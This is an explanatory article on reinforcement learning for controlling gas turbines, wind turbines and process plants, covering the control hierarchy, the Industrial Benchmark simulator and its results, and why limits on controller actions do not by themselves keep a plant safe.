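# Reinforcement learning in control of industrial plants: safety constraints and failure risks in gas turbines, wind turbines and process plants

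## How plants are controlled and where a learned controller fits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses the results of actions to learn what to do in each situation. Engineers have applied it to industrial plants, where an action adjusts a fuel valve, a turbine blade or a cooling-water pump. A *plant*, in this sense, is any physical system under control, such as a gas turbine, a wind farm or a distillation column. A *learned controller* is a rule produced by reinforcement learning that now runs on a plant.

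Turbines and chemical plants ran automatically long before anyone tried reinforcement learning on them. Their control systems have layers, most of them simple and well understood. A learned controller has to fit into one of these layers, and how much harm a bad decision can do depends largely on which one.

The layers all use the same basic control loop. An instrument takes a measurement, and a controller compares it with a *setpoint*, a target value that comes from outside the controller. The controller then adjusts a valve, motor or other actuator, the plant responds, and the instrument measures again.

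### A gas turbine

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas expand through bladed wheels, which turn the compressor and, in a power station, a generator. Instruments measure shaft speed, power, exhaust temperature, bearing vibration, pressure pulsations in the combustion chamber and pollutants in the exhaust. The control system can change the total fuel flow, the angle of the vanes that admit air, and the fuel split, which is the share of fuel sent through each passage in a burner.

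According to *Gas Turbines* (2019), a loss-prevention data sheet from the insurer FM Global, measuring the gas temperature at the turbine inlet is impractical. Control systems infer it from the outlet temperature and regulate fuel when it reaches its limit. Over-firing shortens the life of the hot parts and can destroy them.

Hans (2014), in *Advancing the Applicability of Reinforcement Learning to Autonomous Control*, a doctoral thesis from his time at Siemens, says a gas turbine's controller should deliver the demanded power while keeping combustion vibrations and emissions of carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides (NOx) low. These aims conflict. NOx forms mainly where nitrogen and oxygen from the air react at high temperature. In Mechanical Engineering's *That Elusive Hum* (2002), the engineers Tim Lieuwen and Keith McManus explain that a combustor can avoid most of it by staying below about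 1,800 K, whereas flames in older designs could exceed 2,100 K. Modern combustors keep the flame cooler by mixing the fuel, before it burns, with much more air than it needs ("lean" combustion). Regulation strongly encourages this. The US EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) limit NOx from a new natural gas turbine at high load to between 5 and 25 parts per million, depending on the turbine's size, use and efficiency.

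Lean flames tend to oscillate, which engineers call *combustion dynamics*, or humming. Lieuwen and McManus compare it to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. A pressure disturbance makes the flame's heat output fluctuate, which drives sound waves that reflect off the chamber walls and disturb the flame again. The oscillation grows until it levels off, typically at a few pounds per square inch and several hundred cycles a second. Less than 0.01 percent of the combustion energy is enough to sustain an oscillation of one pound per square inch, but the oscillations can crack metal. EPRI's *Tuning Approaches for DLN Combustor Performance and Reliability* (2005) warns of severe damage to the combustion chamber, and potentially to the turbine behind it, unless the fluctuations are reduced quickly. Sending more fuel to a richer pilot flame generally steadies combustion but raises NOx,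 so an operator tuning the fuel split looks for a setting that keeps both the oscillations and NOx within limits in that day's weather.

*Overspeed* is a faster danger. The shaft obeys

J · dω/dt = T_drive − T_load

where J is the inertia of the rotating parts, ω their speed, T_drive the torque from the hot gas and T_load the torque that the generator takes out. If the generator suddenly disconnects from the grid, T_load falls to almost nothing while fuel is still burning, and the shaft accelerates. Stress in a spinning wheel rises with the square of its speed, so a wheel that runs fast enough bursts.

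*Fatigue* is the slow growth of cracks under loads that repeat many times, though no single load would break the part. Humming causes it in the combustor, and heating and cooling cause it throughout the machine.

### A wind turbine

The same shaft equation holds for a wind turbine, with wind in place of hot gas. Khalili-Amirabadi, Jalaeian-Farimani and Ghane (2026), in *Model Predictive Control of Wind Turbines*, give the usual expression for the power that the rotor extracts:

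P = ½ · ρ · A · Cp(λ, β) · v³, with λ = R · ω / v

Here ρ is air density, A is the area the blades sweep, v is the wind speed and R is the rotor radius. Cp is the fraction of the wind's power that the rotor captures. It depends on the blade pitch β (the angle to which motors turn each blade about its lengthwise axis) and on λ, the ratio of blade-tip speed to wind speed.

A wind turbine's control system adjusts generator torque, blade pitch and yaw. In light wind it adjusts torque to keep the tip-speed ratio λ near the value that gives the highest power coefficient Cp. In strong wind it pitches the blades to shed power and hold the rotor at its rated speed. Yaw control acts more slowly, turning the machine on its tower to face the wind. A turbine has dozens of instruments besides its rotor-speed sensor, but Pao and Johnson (2009) point out in *A Tutorial on the Control of Wind Turbines and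 Wind Farms* that the torque and pitch loops usually use only rotor speed as feedback, even though the wind can differ considerably across the rotor.

Wind turbine owners want energy, but they also want the blades, tower and gearbox to last. Pitch and torque affect all of these, so an adjustment that smooths the power may make the tower sway more. Turbines in a wind farm also interfere with one another, because each leaves a wake of slower, rougher air. Most farms ignore this and point every turbine straight into the wind, a strategy that *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (2026) describes as greedy. Yawing a front turbine slightly out of the wind can push its wake aside and raise the farm's total output.

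### The layers, from bottom to top

At the bottom are PID controllers, one for each quantity that the plant must hold steady. PID stands for proportional, integral, derivative. If e is the gap between setpoint and measurement, the controller's output is

u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫e dt + Kd · de/dt

The first term of a PID controller reacts to the present gap between the measured value and its target. The second accumulates past gaps, which removes an error that would otherwise persist. The third reacts to how quickly the gap is changing. An engineer tunes the controller by choosing the constant that multiplies each term. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) reports that PID still dominates this layer in process plants, and that its weak point is tuning on complex or changing equipment.

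The next layer up is often model predictive control (MPC). At each step, an MPC controller uses a mathematical model of the plant to compute the sequence of moves with the best predicted result over a limited time ahead, subject to constraints. It applies the first move, then repeats the calculation. MPC can coordinate several actuators, which separate PID loops do badly. In a chemical plant, it commonly sends setpoints to the PID loops below.

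The *distributed control system* (DCS) is the plant's ordinary computer control system, including the control loops, alarms and operator screens. Operators use it to choose targets, start and stop equipment, and respond to alarms. Wind power has a similar hierarchy under other names. University of Notre Dame's *Wind Turbine Control* describes a farm controller that manages power across many turbines, a supervisory controller in each turbine that starts it and shuts it down, and dynamic controllers for rotor speed and pitch.

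The interlocks and the safety system are separate from these controls. An *interlock* is fixed logic that blocks an action or shuts equipment down when a limit is reached. *Gas Turbines* recommends an overspeed trip, independent of the speed governor, that cuts the fuel if the governor fails. It favours using three sensors and requiring two to agree, because this improves reliability and reduces false trips. If the turbine overheats, the temperature controller first cuts back fuel. If that fails, an alarm gives the operator time to reduce load, and if the temperature still climbs, the protection system trips the turbine.

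### Where a learned controller usually sits

In most designs, the learned controller sits above the existing loops and adjusts their setpoints or adds a *trim*, a small correction to a value that another controller or an operator has chosen. Hans describes this arrangement for a gas turbine. Operators traditionally choose the fuel fractions from tables and experience. The learned controller replaces the tables, and the conventional low-level controllers still bring the turbine to the chosen working point and hold it there. Hans sees little to gain from replacing those low-level controllers because they already work well.

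*Noise Steering* (2026) does something comparable for a simulated wind farm that must stay below a noise limit. At each step, the learned controller can change a turbine's yaw setpoint by at most 5 degrees and its power setpoint by at most 1 megawatt. Yaw must stay within 40 degrees either side, and power between 0 and 5 megawatts. In other designs, the learned component supplies settings for a trusted controller. Gu (2026) uses reinforcement learning to find good operating parameters for a simple PID controller in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Bloor and colleagues describe a scheme in which a learned controller chooses economic schedules while an MPC layer beneath it keeps the plant within its constraints.

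When a learned controller only supplies setpoints, the lower loops still stabilise the plant, so the controller can work slowly and operators can switch it off without losing control of the machine. But a PID loop will hold a bad setpoint accurately too, and limits on the setpoint don't always prevent this. For example, a fuel split well inside its permitted range can still cause pressure oscillations in the combustor.

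In direct control, the learned controller commands the valves itself, with no PID loop in between. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Transient Control of Liquid Rocket Engines* (2020) tried this in simulation on an engine's flow valves. The learned controller held chamber pressure and the overall mixture ratio better than PID controllers did, partly by opening valves and then drawing them back, and it could account for the firing of the turbine starter. This is a real gain for a fast, strongly coupled process. But the controller's errors reach the hardware at once, and it must provide everything the PID loop did, including stability and the removal of lasting errors. Bloor and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning does not inherently address either.

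A separate choice is whether a person approves each move. In *closed loop* the controller's outputs take effect with no such approval.

### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

At each time step, the program receives an *observation*, which for a turbine tuner might be the current power, air temperature, emissions and pulsation level. It chooses an *action*, such as a small change in two fuel fractions. It then receives a *reward*, a number computed from plant measurements that is high when power is on target and emissions and pulsation are low. The program learns a *policy*, the rule that turns observations into actions.

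The program does not try to maximise the next reward alone. It maximises the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Many methods estimate Q(s, a), the return expected from taking action a in situation s and acting well from then on. If the estimate is accurate, the best policy is to pick the action with the highest Q. To get the estimate, the program must sometimes try actions that do not look best, which is called *exploration*.

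The standard theory assumes that the program has access to the plant's *state*, a description complete enough to determine, together with the action, the probabilities of what happens next, so earlier history adds no information. A chessboard nearly meets this condition, but a plant seldom does because it has *hidden states*, conditions that affect its future but that no instrument measures directly, such as deposits on compressor blades. The proper model is then a partially observed decision process, in which the policy must choose actions using only observations.

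*Learning-Based Decision Making for Combustion Phasing Control in Multi-Fuel CI Engines* (2026) describes controllers trained on a simulated engine to keep combustion correctly timed while the fuel's readiness to ignite drifted. One controller received only the timing error and its latest change. As the fuel became harder to ignite, it drove the electrical ignition aid close to its maximum, well above the level used by a controller that had fuel information. Near cycle 4,750 of 5,000 it had used up its energy budget, so the ignition aid dropped to zero and combustion came severely late. More training would not have fixed this, because the same timing error required different actions with different fuels. Hans addresses this lack of information by adding a state estimator, which combines measurements from several past steps into a fuller description of the turbine.

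### How a plant differs from a game

Reinforcement learning earned much of its reputation by playing backgammon, Atari video games and Go. Hein, Depeweg and colleagues, who built a simulated plant called the Industrial Benchmark, doubt that lessons from these games carry over to turbines (*A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*, 2017).

Their first reason is that a game offers a list of moves, while a valve can take any position between two stops. Deep Q-learning, the method used in the Atari programs, scores every move on the list and picks the best. With ten positions per actuator, three actuators make a thousand combinations and six make a million. In *Reinforcement learning to maximise wind turbine energy generation*, Soler, Mariño and colleagues (2024) kept the list short on a simulated 2.3-megawatt turbine by allowing only seven moves: yaw, pitch or rotor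 speed up or down by one unit, or no change. A ten-degree pitch change then takes ten steps, during which yaw and rotor speed cannot change. Soler and colleagues argue that real actuators typically move in discrete steps anyway. This is a fair defence for yaw but a poor one for a fuel split, whose best value may lie between two steps, so that the policy would keep switching between them. This difference between games and plants is the easiest to resolve, because other learning methods output continuous actions directly.

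Resets are harder to replace. A game-playing program can start a new game after it loses. When the policy of Soler and colleagues tried a forbidden move in training, the simulator imposed a large penalty and returned the turbine to its previous state. In later tests they let the policy take any action, assuming it had learned the boundaries. On a real machine, an operator cannot undo an overspeed. Shutting down and restarting also causes wear. TWI's *Factors influencing maintenance intervals for gas turbines* equates one trip from full load with eight normal starts in the life it consumes. Robot experiments suggest that learning without resets can also produce worse policies. In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), policies that learned this way from simple state measurements earned high reward during training but performed very poorly when tested.

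Trials are also scarce. TD-Gammon, the program that reached master level at backgammon, needed several hundred thousand games by Hans's account. If a gas turbine took five minutes to settle after each change of fuel split, 300,000 single changes would take almost three years, even without allowing for sequences of moves. Many of those changes would be bad, because exploration involves deliberately random actions, which Soler and colleagues set at 20 to 30 percent. For a real wind farm, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control via Expert Demonstrations* (2026) estimates that the early learning phase could reduce output for years, and so rules out direct deployment.

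Reinforcement learning methods for games can handle delayed rewards, as in chess, where the only reward may come with the last move. In a plant, the measurements themselves are also delayed and noisy. Hein and colleagues report delayed and blurred effects from industrial practice, including in the heating process during combustion. A game method that treats the latest reading as the full state will attribute a change to the wrong action. For example, it may raise a fuel share, register no effect, and raise it again before the first increase shows up in the measurements, so that both effects then appear together.

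Wind, air temperature, fuel quality and demanded load are *external drivers*, influences on the plant that the controller cannot change. Wind power grows with the cube of wind speed, so a 10 percent stronger wind brings about 33 percent more power at the same Cp. If a learner compares rewards before and after a yaw movement without accounting for the wind, it will wrongly attribute the extra power from a gust to the yaw movement.

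Hein and colleagues write that in the industrial tasks behind their work, the reward function had "always been known explicitly", as a formula over measured quantities, whereas a game program typically receives its score from the game and has to discover what produces it. Engineers can therefore recompute the reward for old records, or change a weight and learn again from the same data. A game method that treats the reward as an unknown signal wastes this knowledge. However, a plant's formula is an engineer's attempt to put power, emissions and wear on one scale, so it does not define success the way a game's score defines winning. Hein and colleagues add that the formula sometimes needed adjustment before it expressed the real aim.

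Finally, a turbine runs for years, much longer than a game lasts. Soler and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95, so a reward 20 steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. With an action every three seconds, as in the dynamic simulations of *Noise Steering*, 20 steps is one minute. TWI gives 8,000 equivalent operating hours as the usual interval to a combustor inspection. Training with a one-minute horizon won't teach a policy to avoid damage that appears at that inspection, unless the reward penalizes wear as it builds up. The machine also changes over those years, so a policy that suited it when clean may work less well as it wears.

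### Where the contrast is weaker than it sounds

Most learned controllers for plants are first trained in a simulator, which can be reset as often as a game. The wind turbine, wind farm and rocket studies above all used one, so "no reset, few trials" describes the plant but not necessarily the training. Soler and colleagues used a method developed for games, with few changes, and it captured more energy than a PID controller in every simulated wind they tried. Some processes also have natural episodes. A batch reactor, for example, is filled, run and emptied before the next batch starts, although a spoiled batch still costs money.

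Training in simulation requires a simulator, but *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that many real systems have none and that building one can be extremely hard. Where one exists, the policy also learns its errors. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), which draws on a deployment at a research factory, lists dependence on simulated dynamics among the problems that arose in practice. It also judges that learning on the live system looks feasible there, if exploration is safe and the methods need little data.

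How much a simulator helps depends on how well the physics is understood. The aerodynamics of a single wind turbine in steady wind are understood well enough that a fast model gives useful training. Combustor humming is less well understood. In 2002, Lieuwen and McManus could explain the feedback loop behind it but not why its amplitude settles at one pound per square inch instead of ten. A policy that tunes fuel splits needs to know the amplitude, because it determines whether the combustor is merely noisy or cracks.

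## The Industrial Benchmark, a simulated plant with turbine-like difficulties

Hein and colleagues, most of them at Siemens, published the Industrial Benchmark as free software in 2017. They drew on industrial work such as gas and wind turbine control to write its equations. University groups seldom get plant data, so they had been testing new learning methods on pendulums and video games. The benchmark is meant to be about as hard to control as a real system without approximating one, so that searching for a good policy resembles searching for the best valve settings of a gas turbine or the best pitch angles and rotor speeds of a wind turbine.

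### Three steerings and a load

The policy adjusts three numbers, which Hein and colleagues call steerings: velocity v, gain g and shift h. None of them stands for a particular valve. Each lies between 0 and 100. At every time step the policy outputs three values Δv, Δg and Δh between −1 and 1, and the simulator applies them as changes:

v ← v + 1 · Δv

g ← g + 10 · Δg

h ← h + 5.75 · Δh

The benchmark limits velocity, gain and shift to values between 0 and 100. Crossing that range takes at least 100 steps for velocity, 10 for gain and 18 for shift. A policy therefore has to start a large reduction in velocity long before the lower value is needed, but it can change gain quickly.

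A fourth number, the setpoint p, also lies between 0 and 100. The policy can read it but cannot change it. Hein and colleagues compare this external driver to the load demanded from a power plant or the wind speed at a turbine. Despite its name, it is not a target that velocity or any other steering has to reach. A higher setpoint raises the plant's operating cost and changes which settings are good. Experimenters can hold it constant or let it ramp at a constant rate for 1 to 100 steps before the simulator draws a new rate.

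The reward is

r = −c − 3f

where c is consumption (fuel or power, say) and f is fatigue. The policy observes both.

### Operating cost and its delay

Most of the consumption comes from an operating cost θ:

θ = exp((2p + 4v + 2.5g) / 100)

With velocity and gain both at 50, θ is about 70 at a setpoint of 50 and about 191 at a setpoint of 100. Only lowering velocity or gain reduces θ. One full step of velocity changes θ by about 4 percent, and one full upward step of gain raises it by 28 percent.

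The policy never sees θ itself. What reaches the consumption reading is a weighted average of old values:

θᶜ(t) = [θ(t−5) + 2θ(t−6) + 3θ(t−7) + 2θ(t−8) + θ(t−9)] / 9

Suppose the setpoint, velocity and gain are all 50 and the policy raises velocity by one unit. The operating cost immediately rises by 2.9, but the next four readings show none of the increase. The fifth shows a rise of 0.3, the seventh 1.9, and only the ninth the full 2.9. The simulator also adds random noise to every reading, with a standard deviation of 1 plus 2 percent of the consumption. This is about 2.4 here and twice as large at a consumption of 191, so no single reading can reveal the effect of a small velocity change.

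### A steering that should never stand still

Shift affects consumption through a second term, which Hein and colleagues call mis-calibration. This term depends on the effective shift, h/20 − p/50 − 1.5, which the simulator limits to between −1.5 and 1.5. The effective shift is zero when h = 30 + 0.4p, which means a shift of 50 at a setpoint of 50 and a shift of 70 at a setpoint of 100.

The narrow band within 2.6 units of shift on either side of this centre is called the "safe zone", though it has nothing to do with safety. The penalty is moderate and steady inside the band, but outside it three hidden variables start to move the point of lowest penalty. A policy that goes straight to the best value and stays there does well for a few steps, but then the optimum moves away and the penalty rises until the policy returns to the band. The best strategy is to swing shift about 20 units to each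 side of the centre, completing a full cycle every 24 steps. The limit of 5.75 on each move comes from this swing, whose fastest step needs a move of 20 · sin(15°) ≈ 5.2, or 90 percent of the limit.

The mis-calibration term runs from −1 to about 1.23, and the simulator multiplies it by 25, so good timing lowers consumption by up to 25 and bad timing raises it by up to 31. Hein and colleagues wanted a task in which no fixed operating point is optimal, and they borrowed the shape of the penalty from quantum physics. This part of the benchmark is the least like a real plant. A real actuator that cycled all day would wear out, but the reward does not penalize wear. *Learning Control Policies for Variable Objectives from Offline Data* (2023) later added a wear penalty based on how much shift had varied over the last ten steps.

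### The conflict between cost and fatigue

Lower velocity and lower gain save operating cost, but they raise the basic fatigue:

f_b = max(0, 30000 / (5v + 100) − 0.01g²)

f = f_b · (1 + 2α) / 3

Here α is an amplification between 0 and 1. Fatigue has a weight of 3 in the reward, so the deduction is f_b · (1 + 2α). With velocity and gain at 50, f_b is about 61, so the deduction is about 61 when α is 0 and about 172 when α is 0.92, the typical value after the jump described below.

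The best velocity depends on the setpoint, which the policy can read, and on the condition of the fatigue process, which it has to infer. At a setpoint of 50, lowering velocity from 50 to 40 cuts the operating cost by 23, from 70 to 47, and raises f_b by 14. If α is near zero, the net gain is about 9 per step. If α is 0.92, the fatigue penalty rises by 40, and the same change produces a net loss of about 17. At a setpoint of 100, the change cuts the operating cost by 63, which outweighs the added fatigue in both cases.

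The two effects also differ in timing, since fatigue responds in the same step while the saving in operating cost takes five to nine steps to appear. A learner that optimized only the next reward would account for only the loss, and would raise velocity when it should lower it.

### The runaway

Behind α are two hidden variables, one tied to gain and the other to velocity and gain together. While such a variable μ is below 1.2, it follows

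μ ← 0.9 · μ + η/3

where η is random noise. From 1.2 upward the rule changes to

μ ← min(5, 1.1 · μ)

Noise no longer affects μ, which grows by 10 percent a step until it reaches 5 after 15 steps. Fatigue then jumps. Hein and colleagues plotted a run with random actions in which the hidden variable began to climb around step 80 and fatigue jumped around step 100.

The equations in the 2017 paper do not quite produce this behaviour. As printed, part of η passes through a logistic function, which turns any non-negative number into at least 0.5. μ would then head for 1.67 or more and pass 1.2 within 13 steps from zero under almost any policy, so the quiet 80 steps in the plot could not happen. *Introduction to the "Industrial Benchmark"* (Hein, Hentschel and colleagues, 2017) gives the same noise without the logistic step, as an exponential random number with mean 0.05, which on its own would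 keep μ near 0.17. The printed condition for the jump looks wrong as well. It requires the larger hidden variable to equal exactly 1.2, which a growing decimal number would almost never do, and the 20-step gap in the plot suggests that fatigue actually jumps when the variable reaches its ceiling of 5. The released program is therefore a more reliable basis for rebuilding the benchmark than the printed formulas.

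The simpler noise makes it possible to calculate how the runaway depends on gain. The rest of η consists of random shocks, which become more likely and larger as gain falls. At a setpoint of 50, the gain-linked variable averages about 0.27 if the policy holds gain at 50. At a gain of 10, the average would be 1.06, close enough to the threshold that a run of shocks carries it over. At zero gain, it would be 1.75, making the runaway practically certain. A policy that reduces consumption by cutting gain may therefore do well for dozens of steps before fatigue jumps.

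Once the gain-linked variable exceeds 1.2, it grows regardless of the noise, so returning gain to 50 does not help. By the published formulas, it resets only when gain rises above about 87, where the operating cost is two and a half times its level at a gain of 50. The same steerings at the same setpoint can therefore produce very different fatigue, depending on the policy's earlier actions.

### Six observed values out of twenty

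Hein and colleagues count 20 values in the full state. The policy observes six of these: the three steerings, the setpoint, consumption and fatigue. The other 14 are the last nine operating costs, the three variables that move the mis-calibration optimum, and the two fatigue variables.

Some of these 14 variables are harder to recover than others. A policy that remembers nine steps can calculate the old operating costs exactly from past velocity, gain and setpoint. The mis-calibration variables follow fixed rules, so a long enough record of shift and setpoint determines them. Random shocks drive the two fatigue variables, so the policy can only estimate them from the fatigue readings. These two are also the only ones that can grow out of control.

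### The first learning results

Hein, Udluft and colleagues reported the first detailed comparison of methods in *Batch Reinforcement Learning on the Industrial Benchmark* (2017). The methods learned only from recorded data, with no experiments during learning. To collect the data, the researchers ran the simulator ten times at each of ten setpoints, with random actions for 1,000 steps a run, which gave 100,000 transitions. They used these to train a model made of two neural networks, one that predicts consumption from the past 30 steps and one that predicts fatigue from the past 10.

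Three methods then used the records or the model:

- Neural fitted Q-iteration (NFQ) estimates Q from the records, over and over. It needs a list of actions, so each steering could only go fully up, fully down or stay, which makes 27 combinations.
- The recurrent control neural network (RCNN) trains a policy network by running it inside the model.
- The particle swarm optimization policy (PSO-P) stores no rule at all. Like model predictive control, it plans afresh at each step, here by searching the neural model for the best 50-step sequence of actions.

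Average reward per step came out as follows.

| Setpoint | NFQ | RCNN | PSO-P | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −102.24 | −110.16 | −87.83 | −79.75 |
| 70 | −194.65 | −183.70 | −192.61 | −168.78 |
| 100 | −240.33 | −233.55 | −225.87 | −204.96 |
| Mean of all ten | −170.66 | −167.01 | −159.84 | −145.49 |

The last column is a bound that no policy on a plant could quite reach, because the researchers found it by searching the true equations with the future random numbers already known. The *Introduction* gives about −291 for random actions and about −270 for the first attempts at learning, which used 10,000 records. PSO-P therefore covered roughly 90 percent of the distance between random behaviour and the bound using only records of random behaviour, which was a strong result for 2017.

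PSO-P was also the most consistent method. At a setpoint of 10, its ten runs scored between −86 and −89, while those of RCNN ranged from −96 to −122. The RCNN policies had all shown similar errors in training, so those errors were little help in predicting which policies would do badly. Only PSO-P found the 24-step swing of shift. RCNN swung shift with the wrong period, and the best NFQ policy held it near the centre. But PSO-P took almost 8 seconds to choose an action, even with 96 processors. That might be fast enough for a fuel split that operators adjust every few minutes, but not for the speed of a rotor.

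The NFQ runs show a risk of learning from records alone. Policies improved for the first 30 to 40 rounds of training and then got worse, and by round 200 one could not steer the plant at all. Nothing in the training process indicated when to stop. Hein and colleagues got usable policies only by testing each round's policy on the neural model and keeping the best, so NFQ, which is supposed to work without a model, needed one to select a policy. The models were least accurate on wear. The *Introduction* describes early trials in which networks predicted consumption to within about 4 percent but fatigue only to within about 24 percent.

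Random actions across the whole range produce useful training data, but no plant operator would permit them. Hein and colleagues proposed a more realistic test in which the records come from a safe but mediocre controller that seldom deviates from its usual actions. *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests later methods on sixteen datasets in which between 0 and 100 percent of actions are random. Hein and colleagues also suggested a transfer test with many records at a setpoint of 50 and few at 75, since a company often has long records from one turbine and short ones from its neighbour.

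Not all scores published for the Industrial Benchmark are comparable. Gu treats the setpoint as a target that velocity must reach, going from 50 to 70, and calls the original reward flawed because it encourages inaction. The original reward does lack a tracking term, but the original task has no target to track, and a policy that does nothing in that task misses the gains from swinging shift. Gu's replacement reward adds a penalty for tracking error and multiplies consumption and fatigue by 0.005, so wear has almost no effect on the reward. The best policy learned with this reward sent a gain action of −1 at every step. Under the published equations, that lowers gain from 50 to zero in five steps, and the runaway is most likely at zero gain.

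### What the benchmark leaves out

The Industrial Benchmark has no explicit safety limits. The steerings range from 0 to 100, but no combination of them is forbidden, and no interlock trips the plant. A policy can run with fatigue at its amplified level for thousands of steps, and the only penalty is lower reward. Fatigue also does not accumulate the way cracks grow in a real turbine. It depends on the present settings and the two hidden variables, so even a year of hard running brings the simulated plant no closer to breaking.

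In the Industrial Benchmark, consumption readings are noisy, but sensors never stick, drift or go dead, and every command reaches its actuator. Even a policy with an excellent score has therefore not been tested on a frozen temperature reading or a valve that fails to move.

An average can also hide the events that matter most for safety. With velocity and gain at 50, the jump in α from zero to 0.92 lowers the reward by about 111 points per step. PSO-P beat RCNN by about 7 points on average. A policy with a 7-point advantage at every step before this penalty could spend 6 steps in every 100 in the amplified state and still score higher on average than one that never entered it. This may be acceptable for ranking algorithms, but an engineer responsible for a turbine would want to know about those 6 steps first.

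The *Introduction* warns that a simulated task may be too simple, or may pose artificial difficulties that no plant has, and the swinging shift is arguably one of these. A method that cannot cope with the benchmark's nine-step delay and two hidden fatigue variables is unlikely to cope with a combustor, but a good score is not evidence of safety. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Policies by Evolutionary Computation*, a doctoral thesis that uses the benchmark, Hein (2019) writes that complex industrial tasks are "almost never completely testable", so engineers usually cannot identify every undesirable output in advance. He concludes that plant experts are more likely to deploy a learned controller if they can understand its rules, and he develops methods that produce short rules and equations instead of large neural networks.

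## What limits on actions guarantee and what they do not

A few lines of code between the policy and the plant can cut back any command that is too large. A *hard limit* like this holds whatever the policy outputs, even if nobody understands the neural network. Action limits are therefore the easiest safeguard to add to a learned controller, but it is also easy to overestimate how much they protect the plant.

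### Range, step size and rate

If u is the value that goes to an actuator or a lower control loop, the usual limits are

- range: u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max
- step size: |u(t) − u(t−1)| ≤ Δ
- rate of change: |du/dt| ≤ R

A range limit keeps an actuator off its end stops and keeps the plant away from untested settings. However, the range may exclude the best setting, or an extreme one needed in an emergency.

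A step limit caps the effect of a single bad decision. Suppose a faulty reading makes the policy output a yaw of +40 degrees when the turbine is at −40. With the 5-degree step limit in *Noise Steering*, the setpoint moves only to −35, and the next decision can undo the move if the reading is correct again.

A rate limit caps how fast a control setting can change in real time. It protects motors and gears from sudden loads and hot metal from rapid heating, and it gives people time to react. For example, if a fuel trim is 2 percentage points from a dangerous value and can move only 0.1 points a minute, operators have at least 20 minutes before it reaches that value.

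Step limits are easy to confuse with rate limits because a limit of Δ every T seconds caps the average rate at Δ/T. If an engineer shortens the decision interval from three seconds to one without changing the step limit, the permitted average rate triples. Within each step, a step limit still lets the actuator move as fast as its motor can. Neither limit caps the total distance travelled. A policy that yaws a turbine 5 degrees left and 5 degrees right at alternate steps stays within a 5-degree step limit but wears out the yaw drive.

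Both limits also change the learning problem. The actuator's current position determines where the policy can move it next, so the observation has to include that position.

The main drawback of step and rate limits is that they slow recovery when something goes wrong. *Chernobyl Did Not Need To Occur*, a Control Global trade article on the 1986 reactor accident, gives the design rule that valves, control rods and other final control elements should be faster than the process they control. A tight rate limit deliberately imposed on a learned controller for safety can break this rule.

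### Why the plant can still leave its limits

A tank can overflow even if a range limit keeps its inflow valve between 49 and 51 percent open. If the outflow matches the inflow at 50 percent, a valve held at 51 percent lets in slightly more than flows out, and the surplus accumulates until the tank overflows.

In some plants, unlike the tank, a disturbance dies away by itself, so bounded actions keep the state within bounds. For example, a heater with a fixed maximum power can warm a leaky room only to a certain temperature, although that temperature may still be too high.

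Plants whose disturbances grow by themselves do worse. Take a quantity x that grows by 10 percent a step unless the controller subtracts a correction u between 0 and 1:

x(t+1) = 1.1 · x(t) − u(t)

Once x exceeds 10, it grows by more than 1 per step, and even the full correction cannot bring it down. If the correction must start from zero and can rise by only 0.1 per step, this threshold falls to about 6.8. Glattfelder and Schaufelberger (2005), in *Antiwindup and Override Control for Exponentially Unstable Systems with Actuator Constraints*, studied plants of this type with limits on both actuator position and rate. They describe the region from which a standard controller can recover as very limited, and propose a design that enlarges it.

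*Respect the unstable* (Stein, 2003) attributes deaths to inadequate control systems for unstable plants. Most of the dangerous applications Stein has in mind diverge too fast for manual control. A rate limit doesn't give operators of such a plant more time to react, because it slows the actuator but not the plant's divergence.

### A turbine that is lost while its reward is still high

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, built a very small simulated gas turbine, BurnSim, in which this happens. Its state has two numbers: the fuel supply f, which stands for power and lies between 0 and 1, and the humming h. At each step the policy can lower f by 0.05, keep it or raise it by 0.05. Humming then follows

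h' = max(2 · f' · h, f'/5)

where a prime marks the value after the step. The reward is

r = 4 · f'² − ((h' − f'/5) / 5)²

The first term rewards power, and the second penalizes humming above f'/5, the lowest level possible with that much fuel. Hans and colleagues treat any reward below −1 as damage.

Suppose the turbine runs at f = 0.9 with h = 2. The reward is 3.11, about three times the reward for running quietly at half fuel. The policy now cuts fuel as fast as the step limit allows.

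| Cuts so far | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.00 | 3.11 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 3.40 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 5.44 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 8.16 | −0.32 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 11.42 | −3.13 |

The fourth cut causes damage, and no action the policy could have taken from the first row onwards would have prevented it. Each step multiplies humming by 2f', so humming grows until fuel falls to 0.5. Getting there from 0.9 takes eight cuts, during which humming grows 9.8-fold. The reward keeps falling, to about −14. Every action in this sequence is within the fuel range and the step limit.

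The turbine can escape from f = 0.9 only if it starts with humming below about 0.73. The reward is 3.23 at that threshold and 3.11 at a humming value of 2, which is too high for escape, so a policy or operator relying on the present reward has almost no warning. A larger penalty on present humming would help only if it also penalized humming that is still harmless.

The turbine can also enter the trap on the ordinary route to high power. If it starts at f = 0.5 with the least possible humming, 0.1, and raises fuel at every step, it reaches f = 0.85 with humming at 0.98. It can still return from there, but not after one more increase, which takes it to f = 0.9 with humming at 1.76.

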